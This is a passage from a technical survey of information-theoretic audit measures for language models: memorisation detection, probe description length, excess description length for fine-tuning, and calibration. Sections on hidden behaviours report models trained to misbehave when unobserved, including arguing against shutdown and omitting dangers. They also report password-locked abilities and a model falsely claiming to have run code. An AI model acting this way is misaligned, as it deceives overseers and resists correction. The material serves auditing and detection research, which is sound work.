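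The prediction applies to the average text in a collection without duplicates. Real models memorise some texts more than others, and text that appears many times can take up far more than its share of a model's memory. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) found that comparing perplexity with zlib distinguished memorised text from other generated text with high precision. A very large saving is therefore good evidence that a text was in the training data, but a smaller saving doesn't rule this out.

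Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than initial training data, which could make their contents easier to detect. Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) tested this in *WildTrace* by training a 7-billion-parameter model in three stages, first on 2.15 million questions with answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning. For each stage and each of four subjects, they compared 250 items used in training with 250 randomly held back.

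After the first stage, perplexity gave AUCs between 0.54 and 0.66, depending on the subject. After the later stages, they were between 0.45 and 0.53. Averaged over all stages and subjects, perplexity reached 0.532 and the comparison with zlib 0.519. The best of 13 methods, which uses a text's least predictable tokens, reached 0.558. Classifiers given only the texts reached 0.52 to 0.53, so perplexity added almost nothing. Reference models improved detection but did not make it reliable.

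Earlier studies reported AUCs of about 0.8. Many compared texts published before the end of a model's training with texts published after it, so a detector could succeed by picking up on dates and topics. The random split in Zhang and colleagues' test removes those clues. On this evidence, an auditor who finds no sign that a safety test was in a model's training data has learned very little.

### Original phrases and good ones

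A related measure, n-gram novelty, is based on runs of words that don't appear in the training data. Researchers use it to see whether a model writes new text or copies, which matters for privacy and copyright. More recently, some have also used it to measure creativity.

*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared this measure with the judgement of 26 professional writers. The writers read passages from New Yorker fiction and from language models, and marked whether each highlighted expression made sense on its own, fitted its context and seemed original. They made 8,618 such annotations. The researchers counted an expression as creative if it met all three conditions.

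One way to score an expression's novelty is to take each word and find the longest run of words immediately before it that also occurs in the model's training data. Counting how often that run is followed by the same word in the data gives the word a probability. These probabilities are combined into a perplexity for the expression, which is high when its wording is rare in the data.

Rare wording predicted creativity. An increase of one standard deviation in log perplexity roughly doubled the odds that a writer would find an expression creative. But in the top quarter for novelty, writers still rated expressions as not creative about 91% of the time. That percentage is high partly because writers rarely found any expression original, doing so in only about 7% of all ratings. Still, a filter that kept the rarest phrases would keep mostly uncreative ones, such as GPT-5's "a whisper that embarrassed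 the chairs", which didn't fit its context.

Such a filter would also discard good writing. A quarter of the creative expressions had below-average perplexity. One was "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which uses ordinary words and depends on the surrounding passage for its effect. In text by the two open models tested, but not in human writing, rarer wording was also less likely to fit its context.

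A neural language model takes more of the context into account, so its surprisal might work better. Momen, Sitter and colleagues (2026) tested this on metaphors in *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments*. For instance, people rate "arrested" as fairly novel in "The arrested water shone and danced". Surprisal correlated moderately with such ratings, at 0.42 for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.29 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. But on sentences written for experiments or by GPT-4o, larger models did better than smaller ones. The researchers left out the nonsensical sentences in one of their sources, so the results don't show whether surprisal can separate a fresh metaphor from a meaningless one. They mention earlier work that left this unclear.

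*The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (Momen and Zarrieß, 2026) compared surprisal with a much simpler measure, how rare the word is in general use. Across 15,155 metaphorical words, rarity correlated with the novelty ratings at 0.66. Surprisal under a fully trained model with 70 million parameters correlated at 0.45, and surprisal under larger models correlated more weakly.

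Momen and Zarrieß also scored the words with 154 versions of the small model saved during training. Surprisal matched the novelty ratings best after only 128 training steps, with a correlation of 0.62. At that point, surprisal had a correlation of 0.89 with rarity in general use and 0.95 with rarity in the model's own training data, so the model had learned little more than how common each word is. Surprisal matched the ratings less well as the model learned to use context. They warn against treating a strong correlation between surprisal and novelty as evidence that people find unpredictable words creative. The human ratings may also be part of the problem, and Momen and Zarrieß call for ratings based on a clearer theory of originality.

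### Why noise always looks new

Random text gets a high novelty score from almost any measure based on surprisal. If each token is drawn independently and uniformly from OLMo's vocabulary, no model can average less than 16.6 bits per token, however much noise it trains on. Ordinary English averages about 3.7. The complexity correction for images doesn't stop noise from scoring high either. Serrà and colleagues' corrected score still separated noise from photographs perfectly.

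Fresh noise takes about the same number of bits under both models, so the saving is close to zero and memorisation in bits handles noise correctly. A score that puts noise above every poem is also correct for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but it is useless as a measure of creativity, because noise contains nothing that a reader could learn and apply elsewhere.

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of what can be learned, which they call epiplexity. It starts from the minimum description length principle, which judges a model by the length of the model itself plus the length of the data encoded with it. Let $X$ be a dataset and $\mathcal P_T$ the programs that can compute its probability within a time limit $T$. Writing $|P|$ for the length of a program in bits, the best program is

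$$P^\star = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal P_T}\big\{\,|P| + \mathbb E[-\log_2 P(X)]\,\big\}.$$

The epiplexity is $|P^\star|$, the length of the best program. The remaining term, $\mathbb E[-\log_2 P^\star(X)]$, is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that stays unpredictable within the time bound.

Suppose one file holds a million random bits and another holds a million bits of chess games. A 100-bit program can model every bit as a coin toss, and a 5,000-bit program encodes the rules of chess and some common openings.

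| File | Total with the 100-bit program | Total with the 5,000-bit program | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random bits | 100 + 1,000,000 | 5,000 + 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Chess games | 100 + 1,000,000 | 5,000 + 600,000 | 5,000 | 600,000 |

For random bits, the longer program doesn't shorten the encoded data, so the shorter program gives the smaller total. For chess, the extra 4,900 bits of program shorten the encoded data by 400,000 bits. The random file has higher surprisal, but the chess file has 50 times the epiplexity. A file that only repeated 01 would score low on both, because a short program predicts it completely.

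The time limit plays the same role as the class of readers does in usable information. A cryptographic generator can stretch a secret 256-bit number into a million bits, but the file has only 256 bits of entropy by Shannon's measure. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a reader with realistic limits, such a file has nearly the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity, like real noise.

They also tested the idea on real chess games, which they gave to language models in two formats. One listed the moves and then the final position, which follows from the moves by simple rules. The other gave the final position first, so the model had to work out how the players might have reached it. Both formats contain the same facts and, by Shannon's measure, the same total information. With enough computing power, the models found the second format harder to predict but learned more from it. With little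 computing power, the difference disappeared.

Estimating epiplexity requires training models. The easier method, which uses a prequential code, adds up how far the loss on each new batch exceeds the final loss. A more rigorous method is typically 2 to 10 times slower. The easier method usually gives an estimate several times larger, but the two mostly agree on which datasets have more structure.

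Epiplexity would be hard to turn into a safety monitor or a test of creativity. Finzi and colleagues designed it for choosing training data, and it describes whole datasets, so it can't score a single prompt or metaphor. It also measures how much structure a dataset has, regardless of that structure's value. A large collection of skilfully written scam emails could have high epiplexity, and so could a collection of old ideas that every current model has learned.

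## Minimum description length in probes and fine-tuning

The prequential code used to estimate a dataset's epiplexity scores each item before training on it. Researchers have also used such codes to measure how easily a classifier can read a property from a language model's activations and how much a model absorbs from fine-tuning. These measurements can reveal knowledge or abilities that don't appear in the model's answers.

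### Why a probe's accuracy can mislead

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from the activations a language model computes while processing it. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples and leave the language model unchanged. For example, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes probes that predict whether a model is being tested or in real use. The probe chosen for further experiments had an AUC of 0.816. A classifier that saw only the length of the prompt reached 0.584, so length explains little of the probe's success.

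A strong probe may reach high accuracy by learning the task itself, although high accuracy usually counts as evidence that the activations encode the property. Activations normally identify the word the model is processing, so a probe trained on enough examples can memorise that "table" is a noun even if nothing in the language model distinguishes nouns from verbs.

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect when a probe memorises labels. They gave each word a random part of speech and used it wherever the word appeared, so "table" might always count as an adverb. A language model can't have learned these invented labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. Selectivity is the probe's score on the real task minus its score on the control task.

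A control task is only useful if it tests for the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Transplants from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control gives every position its own random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position.

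Selectivity can also be negative, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports for two measures of sentence structure. The control labels depended only on the word, which is easy to read from the activations, while the real labels depended more on the rest of the sentence. The negative values show that the control task was easier, not that the activations contain no information about structure.

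### Two ways to count the cost of a probe

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, evaluate probes by code length instead of accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations for a set of examples, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they already shared a trained probe, the code length would be the summed surprisal of the labels under that probe. Bob has no trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed for him to obtain one.

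The variational code includes the probe's weights explicitly. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a probability distribution $\alpha$ over possible weights. Training produces a second distribution $\beta$, which is narrow for weights whose exact value matters and broad for the others. The code length is

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha) + \mathbb E_{\theta\sim\beta}\big[S(\theta)\big],$$

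where $S(\theta)$ is the summed surprisal of the labels under a probe with weights $\theta$, and the average runs over weights drawn from $\beta$. The KL term is the cost of the probe, and the rest is the cost of the labels. A weight that needs little precision adds few bits. Training minimises the total, so it removes parts of the probe that don't save more bits than they cost.

The online code, Voita and Titov's name for a prequential code, never sends any weights. Alice sends a first block of labels without a probe. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block, use them to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. If there are $K$ possible labels and the blocks end at examples $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, the total is

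$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{j=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_j}\big(y_{t_j+1:t_{j+1}}\mid x_{t_j+1:t_{j+1}}\big),$$

where $x$ stands for the activations, $y$ for the labels and $\theta_j$ for the weights after training on the first $t_j$ examples.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, sent in blocks of 100, 300 and 600, and two layers of a model to compare.

| Block | Labels used to train the probe | Layer A | Layer B |
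|---|---|---|---|
| 100 labels | 0 | 100 × 1 = 100 bits | 100 × 1 = 100 bits |
| 300 labels | 100 | 300 × 0.6 = 180 bits | 300 × 0.9 = 270 bits |
| 600 labels | 400 | 600 × 0.3 = 180 bits | 600 × 0.5 = 300 bits |
| Total | | 460 bits | 670 bits |

Even if the probes are equally accurate after training on all 1,000 labels, the code lengths show that the property is easier to extract from layer A, because its probe needed fewer examples to predict well.

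### Real labels against random ones

Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. Its lowest layer represents each word without context, and the two layers above it add context. The real task was to predict the part of speech of about 950,000 words, and the control task used random tags, as Hewitt and Liang did. The table shows code lengths for the online code, in thousands of bits.

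| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate with random tags than with real ones. A word's random tag never changes, whereas the real tag of a word like "run" depends on the rest of the sentence, which layer 0 does not encode. But the random tags took far more bits to send, because the probe had to learn an arbitrary tag for each word. The variational code gave similar figures for this layer, 163 for the real tags and 267 for the random ones. Its probes began with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, which training reduced to 33 and 49 units for the real tags and to 214 and 137 for the random ones.

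Code length was also less sensitive to the probe's setup. The researchers tried ten combinations of probe depth and width on layer 0. By their count, accuracy favoured the wrong task in eight of the ten, while code length favoured the real tags in all of them. Changing only the random starting point of training could swap the accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2, but their code lengths stayed well apart.

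Another test replaced the weights above layer 0 with random numbers. On a larger set of part-of-speech labels, a probe on layer 1 still reached 95.7% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for the trained model. The online code was about 50% longer for the randomized model, at 294,000 bits compared with 192,000.

The variational and online codes don't always rank models the same way. When the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code for layer 2 was slightly shorter with random weights (54,300 bits) than with trained ones (56,800), but the online code was shorter with trained weights (55,000 against 65,000). *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which variational codes were often much longer than online (prequential) ones. The online code is also easier to run because it needs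 only an ordinary probe.

### Subtracting what a baseline already reveals

A probe may succeed by using simple information that was available without the language model, such as the word's identity. The usual correction is to train a separate probe on that information alone, as a baseline, and subtract its score. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that this penalises activations for lacking information that the baseline already has.

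Suppose a yes-or-no label has an entropy of 1 bit, a probe on the baseline lowers the log loss to 0.6 bits, and a probe on the activations lowers it to 0.7. A probe that sees both might reach 0.35 bits, so the activations would add 0.25 bits to what the baseline provides. Subtracting the separate gains instead gives 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 bits, which wrongly suggests that the activations contribute nothing.

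Conditional probing measures this second quantity. Write $B$ for the baseline and $\phi(X)$ for the activations, and let $H_{\mathcal V}$ be the lowest log loss that any probe in the class $\mathcal V$ can reach. The result is usable information beyond the baseline:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(\phi(X)\to Y\mid B)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B,\phi(X)).$$

In ELMo, plain subtraction gave 0.20 bits of information about a word's part of speech in layer 1 and 0.16 in layer 2. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss between the layers was information that the word alone provides. In RoBERTa, which has twelve layers above its word embeddings, part-of-speech information from context also lasted into deeper layers than plain subtraction had suggested.

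Safety audits have similar baselines to rule out. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a small Qwen model would solve a programming task, using activations from before the model wrote anything. The probe reached an AUC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, perhaps because harder tasks have longer descriptions. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from every activation, the probe still reached 0.842. This adjustment addresses the same concern as conditional probing, which instead keeps the activations intact and gives the probe the baseline as well.

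### Information a model has but may not use

A short code shows that a probe can extract a property easily, but not that the language model uses the property when it produces an answer. *SemanticFold* (2026) notes this limitation of its own probe, which tests only whether the information is accessible.

A probe can recover information from a model without showing that the model uses it, as happens with models trained to forget dangerous or private material. For *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), researchers trained a decoder on each layer's activations with part of the forgotten material, then tested it on the rest. The decoders could still recover the knowledge, so the forgetting methods had mostly just stopped the models from giving it in their answers. This is a failure for anyone worried about leaks, even if the model never uses the information, but the probe doesn't show whether the information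 affected the model's behavior.

Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires an intervention. In *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026) used online codes to check whether the activations of a small time-series forecasting model revealed the frequency of a wave. They then removed the linear information about frequency from the activations and measured the effect on the model's forecasts. An auditor could do the same with a deception probe, by deleting the information it detects and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

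Few safety studies from 2025 or 2026 use description length. One is *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025), which examines how attempts to reduce gender bias change what a model's layers encode. It cites a 2021 finding that some methods for making models ignore misleading correlations had increased the biased information in the models' activations. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations* uses prequential probes to assess explanations that mark the important parts of a model's input. The studies of evaluation-awareness and code-correctness probes report AUCs, which are easier to interpret as error rates but don't measure how much training a probe needed.

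### Drawing out an ability or teaching it

Fine-tuning can also be misleading about where an ability comes from. Suppose a model fails a test of a dangerous skill and passes after fine-tuning. The model may already have had the skill and needed only a prompt to show it, or fine-tuning may have taught the model the skill. A skill that is easy to draw out is a more urgent risk, since someone with little data or computing power might unlock it.

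Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure to help tell these cases apart. Let $\theta_0$ be the model before fine-tuning, $\theta_{i-1}$ the model just before it trains on example $i$, which has input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, and $\theta^*$ the final model. For $n$ examples, the excess description length (EDL) is the prequential code length minus $n$ times the final loss on test data:

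$$\mathrm{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log_2 p_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i\mid x_i)\;-\;n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*).$$

Only the first pass through the data counts towards the code length. Later passes matter through their effect on the final loss.

Suppose the 1,000 yes-or-no labels are now answers in a fine-tuning set, and the model's own predictions encode them in 460 bits. If the final test loss is 0.28 bits per label, the trained model would encode 1,000 new labels in about 280 bits. The EDL is 460 − 280 = 180 bits, the part of the code length that training removed. A second model that also began at chance but took 670 bits to reach the same test loss would have an EDL of 390 bits, meaning it absorbed more than twice as much information during training.

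Voita and Titov had split their online code in almost the same way, but they subtracted the final probe's loss on the training data. Subtracting its loss on test data instead avoids counting bits memorised about particular examples as learning.

### When the excess is negative

The definition can be rewritten as a sum over the training run:

$$\mathrm{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[-\log_2 p_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i\mid x_i)-L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\Big].$$

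Each example is new to the model when it is scored, so if the training and test examples are drawn independently from the same source, the example's expected surprisal equals the current model's expected loss on fresh data. If no training step raises that loss on average, the final model is expected to be at least as good as every earlier one, so neither the individual terms nor their total is negative in expectation.

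Using too high a learning rate or training long after the model has begun to overfit can violate the condition. A single measurement may also fall slightly below zero by chance, because the test set is finite.

Random labels normally give an EDL of zero, but an overconfident model can make it negative. If 1,000 labels are coin flips and the model keeps giving each answer a probability of 1/2, the code length is 1,000 bits, the final loss is 1 bit per label and the EDL is zero. If further passes make the model memorise the training set and give 90% probability to its guesses on new examples, half of those guesses are still wrong, so the test loss rises to about 1.74 bits per label and the EDL falls to about −740 bits. Donoway and colleagues prove that random labels give an expected EDL of zero, but their proof assumes that memorising leaves the test loss unchanged, which isn't true of an overconfident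 model. In their experiments, shuffling the labels brought the EDL close to zero.

### Four toy cases

Donoway and colleagues use other simplified cases to explain what a large or small EDL can mean. One concerns a single decisive example. Suppose a learner considers 1,024 rules equally likely, and only one of them predicts "yes" for a certain input. If the answer is "yes", its surprisal is 10 bits and the learner knows the rule. If it is "no", the learner has eliminated one rule of the 1,024. Averaged over both outcomes, the answer provides about 0.01 bits. A yes-or-no label can therefore supply many bits in a particular case, but never more than 1 bit on average. (The paper wrongly states that the mutual information between a label and the rule can exceed the label's entropy.)

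Very little information may be enough to draw out an ability that a pretrained model already has, because the model may have only a few plausible responses to choose from. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", it could give the number or describe the question as simple addition. If each response has a probability of one half, encoding one example takes 1 bit and shows which kind of answer is wanted. That example could greatly improve the model's score on a whole arithmetic test, even though it taught the model no arithmetic.

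A rule that saves 1 bit on 1% of inputs lowers the average loss by only 0.01 bits, or a total of 10 bits over 1,000 examples. Fine-tuning that planted a harmful response to one rare phrase might therefore barely change the EDL measured on ordinary data.

When measured by EDL, learning a format can look like learning a skill. If every training answer begins "The answer is", the model predicts those words poorly at first and well after a few examples. Their early surprisal adds to the code length but hardly affects the final loss, so the EDL rises before the model has learned anything about the task. Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the tokens that contain the answer.

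The last case is a task with many separate parts. If a model has to see 100 different concepts and each example shows one at random, it needs about 519 examples on average to see them all. The EDL per example can rise as the model approaches full coverage, because each new concept helps it generalise. This helps to distinguish fine-tuning that teaches a new ability, where the EDL per example may rise at first as the dataset grows, from fine-tuning that draws out an existing one, where it should fall from the start. The early effect of format can hide the rise.

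### How little information can unlock an ability

*Bits That Count*, the companion paper on experiments, reports that drawing out an ability a model already has takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to reach a large share of its best performance. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions.

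The most convincing evidence comes from changing what a model knows beforehand. Donoway and colleagues report that first teaching a model a skill, such as multiplication in a different notation, made a later task behave like one that draws out an existing ability, and the information needed for that task fell by a factor of 10 to 100. This is better evidence than comparing easy and hard tasks, because the task stays the same and only the model's preparation differs.

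Limiting the number of trainable parameters gives a related measurement. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. If each parameter takes 16 bits, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, which seems far too little to store a new skill.

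Donoway and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a small set of parameters began to do worse than full fine-tuning once those parameters had to store too much information. The limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter for existing abilities and over 1 bit for new ones. They don't yet have a theory that explains these limits.

### Looking for hidden behaviours

To test methods of drawing out abilities, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, trained models to reveal certain abilities only when given a password. Earlier work had found that a small amount of fine-tuning could unlock the abilities of such models without the password.

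Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, apply the idea to behaviours a model is capable of but rarely shows. They trained five versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, each to misbehave in one way when its instructions implied nobody would review its answers. For example, one failed to mention obvious dangers, and another argued against its own shutdown. Five control models behaved well in all conditions. Ten prompting attacks produced the bad behaviour about equally often in both groups.

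The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 450 examples that openly showed the behaviour but left out the instructions that normally triggered it. They updated only a random fraction of the parameters and used another language model to judge the answers. When they updated 5% of the parameters, all five models with a hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than their controls. Neither group learned the behaviour when the researchers updated too few parameters, and both learned it when they updated too many.

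An auditor may not have a matching control model, so Kane and colleagues also trained each of the five models on all five sets of examples. Four models recovered nearly the full behaviour only when the examples matched their hidden behaviour. The exception was a model that left tasks unfinished. The method also distinguished the original Qwen model from another team's seven models, using examples on related topics instead of the exact behaviour. Those seven were easier cases because they had passed a filter for showing their behaviour clearly.

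Two tests used behaviours that nobody had deliberately put into the models. Gemma 3, an open Google model, tends to express distress in long conversations. Training 15% to 25% of the parameters in an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model, produced this distress at close to its full level. Two other models needed a larger share of the parameters trained. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Training 5% of the adapter's parameters produced these false claims at 64% of the level reached by training all of them. The corresponding figure was 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs.

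The Qwen comparison is less convincing than the one with matched controls. A false claim to have run code may be easier to teach any model than an outburst or drug advice, which safety training discourages. Different models may also learn at different speeds, which affects the Gemma comparison. The matched pairs avoid both problems because the two models in each pair started from the same model and trained on the same examples.

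These experiments fit the view that existing tendencies take less information to bring out, but they measured judged behaviour, not code length. Kane and colleagues didn't establish how often the method would miss a hidden behaviour or wrongly report one. The method also requires examples of the suspected behaviour, and the best fraction of parameters varied from case to case, so an auditor would have to try several fractions.

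### Choices that change the number

Measuring description length makes a probe's exact size matter less, but someone still has to choose the kind of probe. A linear probe may fail to detect a property that a deep network extracts easily. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) explains that the choice is necessary because a family of probability distributions, unlike a single distribution, doesn't determine a code until someone specifies how to encode with it. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of probe as a hypothesis about the form in which the model stores the property.

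The amount of data can also reverse a comparison of description lengths. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) describes a classifier that distinguishes water birds from land birds. It could use the background, which is a simple but unreliable clue, or the bird's body, which is harder to learn. Suppose the background rule takes 50 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits per label to encode, while the body rule takes 300 bits and leaves 0.1. The background rule gives the shorter total below 625 labels, and the body rule gives the shorter total above that. In experiments with altered images of digits, neural networks changed the features they relied on in the order this kind of calculation predicts. A probe trained on a few hundred examples of deception could likewise rely on a simpler clue, such as the topic of the conversation.

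The length of a prequential code also depends on the order of the examples. If the most informative ones come first, the later ones take fewer bits to encode. Shuffling removes the bias but leaves random variation, so Donoway and colleagues recommend using the same order in every comparison, or averaging over several orders, and reporting the uncertainty.

The training algorithm affects both parts of the EDL. In the example with 1,000 labels, a higher learning rate might raise the code length from 460 to 480 bits and lower the final loss from 0.28 to 0.25 bits per label. The EDL would then be 230 bits instead of 180, for the same model and data. Donoway and colleagues think this reflects a real difference in how algorithms learn, but it means an auditor can't compare EDLs from different training set-ups.

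EDL is near zero both when training fails altogether and when the model already performs the task perfectly before fine-tuning. An auditor therefore has to look at how much the model improved as well as how many bits it absorbed. EDL is also defined only for supervised fine-tuning, in which every example has a correct answer. Abilities that a model gains or reveals through reinforcement learning would need a different measure.

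## When the scoring model's probabilities are wrong

Every tool described so far calculates bits from a model's probabilities, so an error in the probabilities becomes an error in the measurement. A constant error is easy to correct. If a scoring model overestimates the surprisal of every text by half a bit per token, the operator can raise the threshold by the same amount. Errors that vary with the subject, the length of the text or the version of the model are harder to correct, because they resemble the differences the tools are meant to detect.

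### Calibration of predictions and of whole texts

A language model is calibrated if the tokens it gives a 70% probability come next 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone doesn't make a prediction informative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a weather forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones. A calibrated scoring model can therefore have a high log loss.

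Base models, which have had only their initial training on text, are usually well calibrated, because that training minimises log loss and poor calibration raises it. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 70% on questions where the answer is "yes" only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability to 60% would cut its log loss from 1.00 to 0.97 bits per question. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that training makes such corrections when they are easy for the model to learn. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and compared the largest group's share of the answers with how often that group's answer was correct. In over 650 tests of base and chat models, the base models that answered without reasoning first were nearly always well calibrated, whatever their size.

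Entropy calibration concerns whole texts. A model $q$ is entropy calibrated if the entropy of its own output equals its log loss on real text from a source $p$:

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim q}\big[-\log_2 q(x)\big]=\mathbb E_{x\sim p}\big[-\log_2 q(x)\big].$$

A model can predict each next token of a human text well and still fail this test. When it scores a human text, its context contains only human writing, but when it generates text, its context fills with its own output, including any mistakes.

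### How errors build up

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) introduced the test in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on real text and 61.2 on its own long outputs, or about 4.6 and 5.9 bits per token. They also showed that good prediction gives little protection in the worst case. For a slightly smoothed model with a KL divergence of $\varepsilon$ nats per token, texts of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $M$, the gap between entropy and log loss is at most

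$$\sqrt{2\varepsilon(T+1)}\left(\ln M+\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{T}\right)\text{ nats per token}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $T=1{,}000$, this bound is more than four times $\ln M$, the highest entropy a token can have, so it rules nothing out.

A small risk at each token can produce a large gap. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going off course at each token and never recovers, 63% of its texts will have gone off course by the thousandth token. If entropy is 4 bits before a text goes off course and 10 bits afterwards, the average entropy at the thousandth token is 7.8 bits.

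*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) measured the effect in newer models. Base models from four families, with up to 72 billion parameters, continued Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. As the text went on, entropy per token kept rising on the models' own text, while log loss per token on human text stayed level or fell slightly.

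Long text sampled directly from a base model can be harder to predict than human text, which is a problem for detectors that treat low perplexity as a sign of machine writing. *A Tale of Two Structures* (Alabdulmohsin and Steiner, 2025) found instead that text from its larger base models had about the same average surprisal as human text, while text from instruction-tuned models had less. It may have found no clear rise because it compared stretches of only 400 tokens and often scored one model's text with another model. Both results imply that low perplexity identifies the style of chat models and misses text from base models.

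### Whether larger models or better methods fix it

Cao and colleagues explain the slow progress with a simplified model that goes off course whenever it produces a token it saw only once in training. If the $i$-th most common token has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, the chance of producing such a token after $m$ training tokens is proportional to $m^{1/\alpha-1}$. For ordinary text, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and more data barely helps, because it keeps adding new rare words. For code, $\alpha$ is about 1.5 and the exponent is about −0.33, so more data helps more.

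The measurements roughly agreed. On ordinary text, the gap hardly shrank with model size in Llama 2 and Pythia. In the newer Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, the exponent was about −0.13, so a model ten times larger had a gap about 26% smaller. On code, the exponent for these newer families was about −0.35, so the same increase in size reduced the gap by 55%. Three collections of text are not many for confirming a law, and Cao and colleagues ask for more.

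The usual repair is to lower the temperature, a setting that makes likely tokens even likelier. It reduces entropy but raises log loss on real text, because the model then gives too little probability to the rarer words that people use. Braverman and colleagues had found a repair without this cost, at least on paper. Raise the probability of every complete text to the same power and rescale:

$$q_a(x)=\frac{q(x)^{1+a}}{Z_a},$$

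where $Z_a$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Choose the $a$ that minimises log loss on real text. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $a$ is zero, which gives

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim p}[\log q(x)]=\mathbb E_{x\sim q_a}[\log q(x)].$$

The adjusted model's log loss then equals its entropy, because $\log q_a$ is a multiple of $\log q$ plus a constant. The adjustment can't raise log loss, because $a=0$, which leaves the model unchanged, was among the options. But $Z_a$ is a sum over every possible text, and with OLMo's vocabulary there are about $10^{5001}$ texts of 1,000 tokens, too many to sum directly.

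Cao and colleagues prove that a method with far fewer steps can do nearly as well. It adjusts each candidate token's probability according to the entropy of what would follow. If two tokens are equally likely, the one followed by higher entropy becomes less likely. The proof assumes that another model can predict this future entropy accurately. The method is still impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token.

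Ahmed and Singh (2026) describe a workable approximation in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*. It looks a limited number of tokens ahead for only a handful of candidates. It improved stories, summaries and answers to maths problems, but they did not test it for scoring text in a detector.

### What post-training does to probabilities

Developers turn a base model into a chat model by instruction tuning, which trains it on example answers, often followed by training on preferences and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards good answers, whether or not the model's probabilities are accurate. A model that always gives the best answer receives more reward than one whose probabilities match how often people write each answer.

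Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured the effect in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, using the probabilities that models gave to answers on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. The table gives the calibration error, which is the average gap between the probability a model gave an answer and how often answers with that probability were right. The chat template is the set of markers that separates the user's turns from the model's.

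| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Instruction-tuned, with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 points | 11.8 points | 16.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
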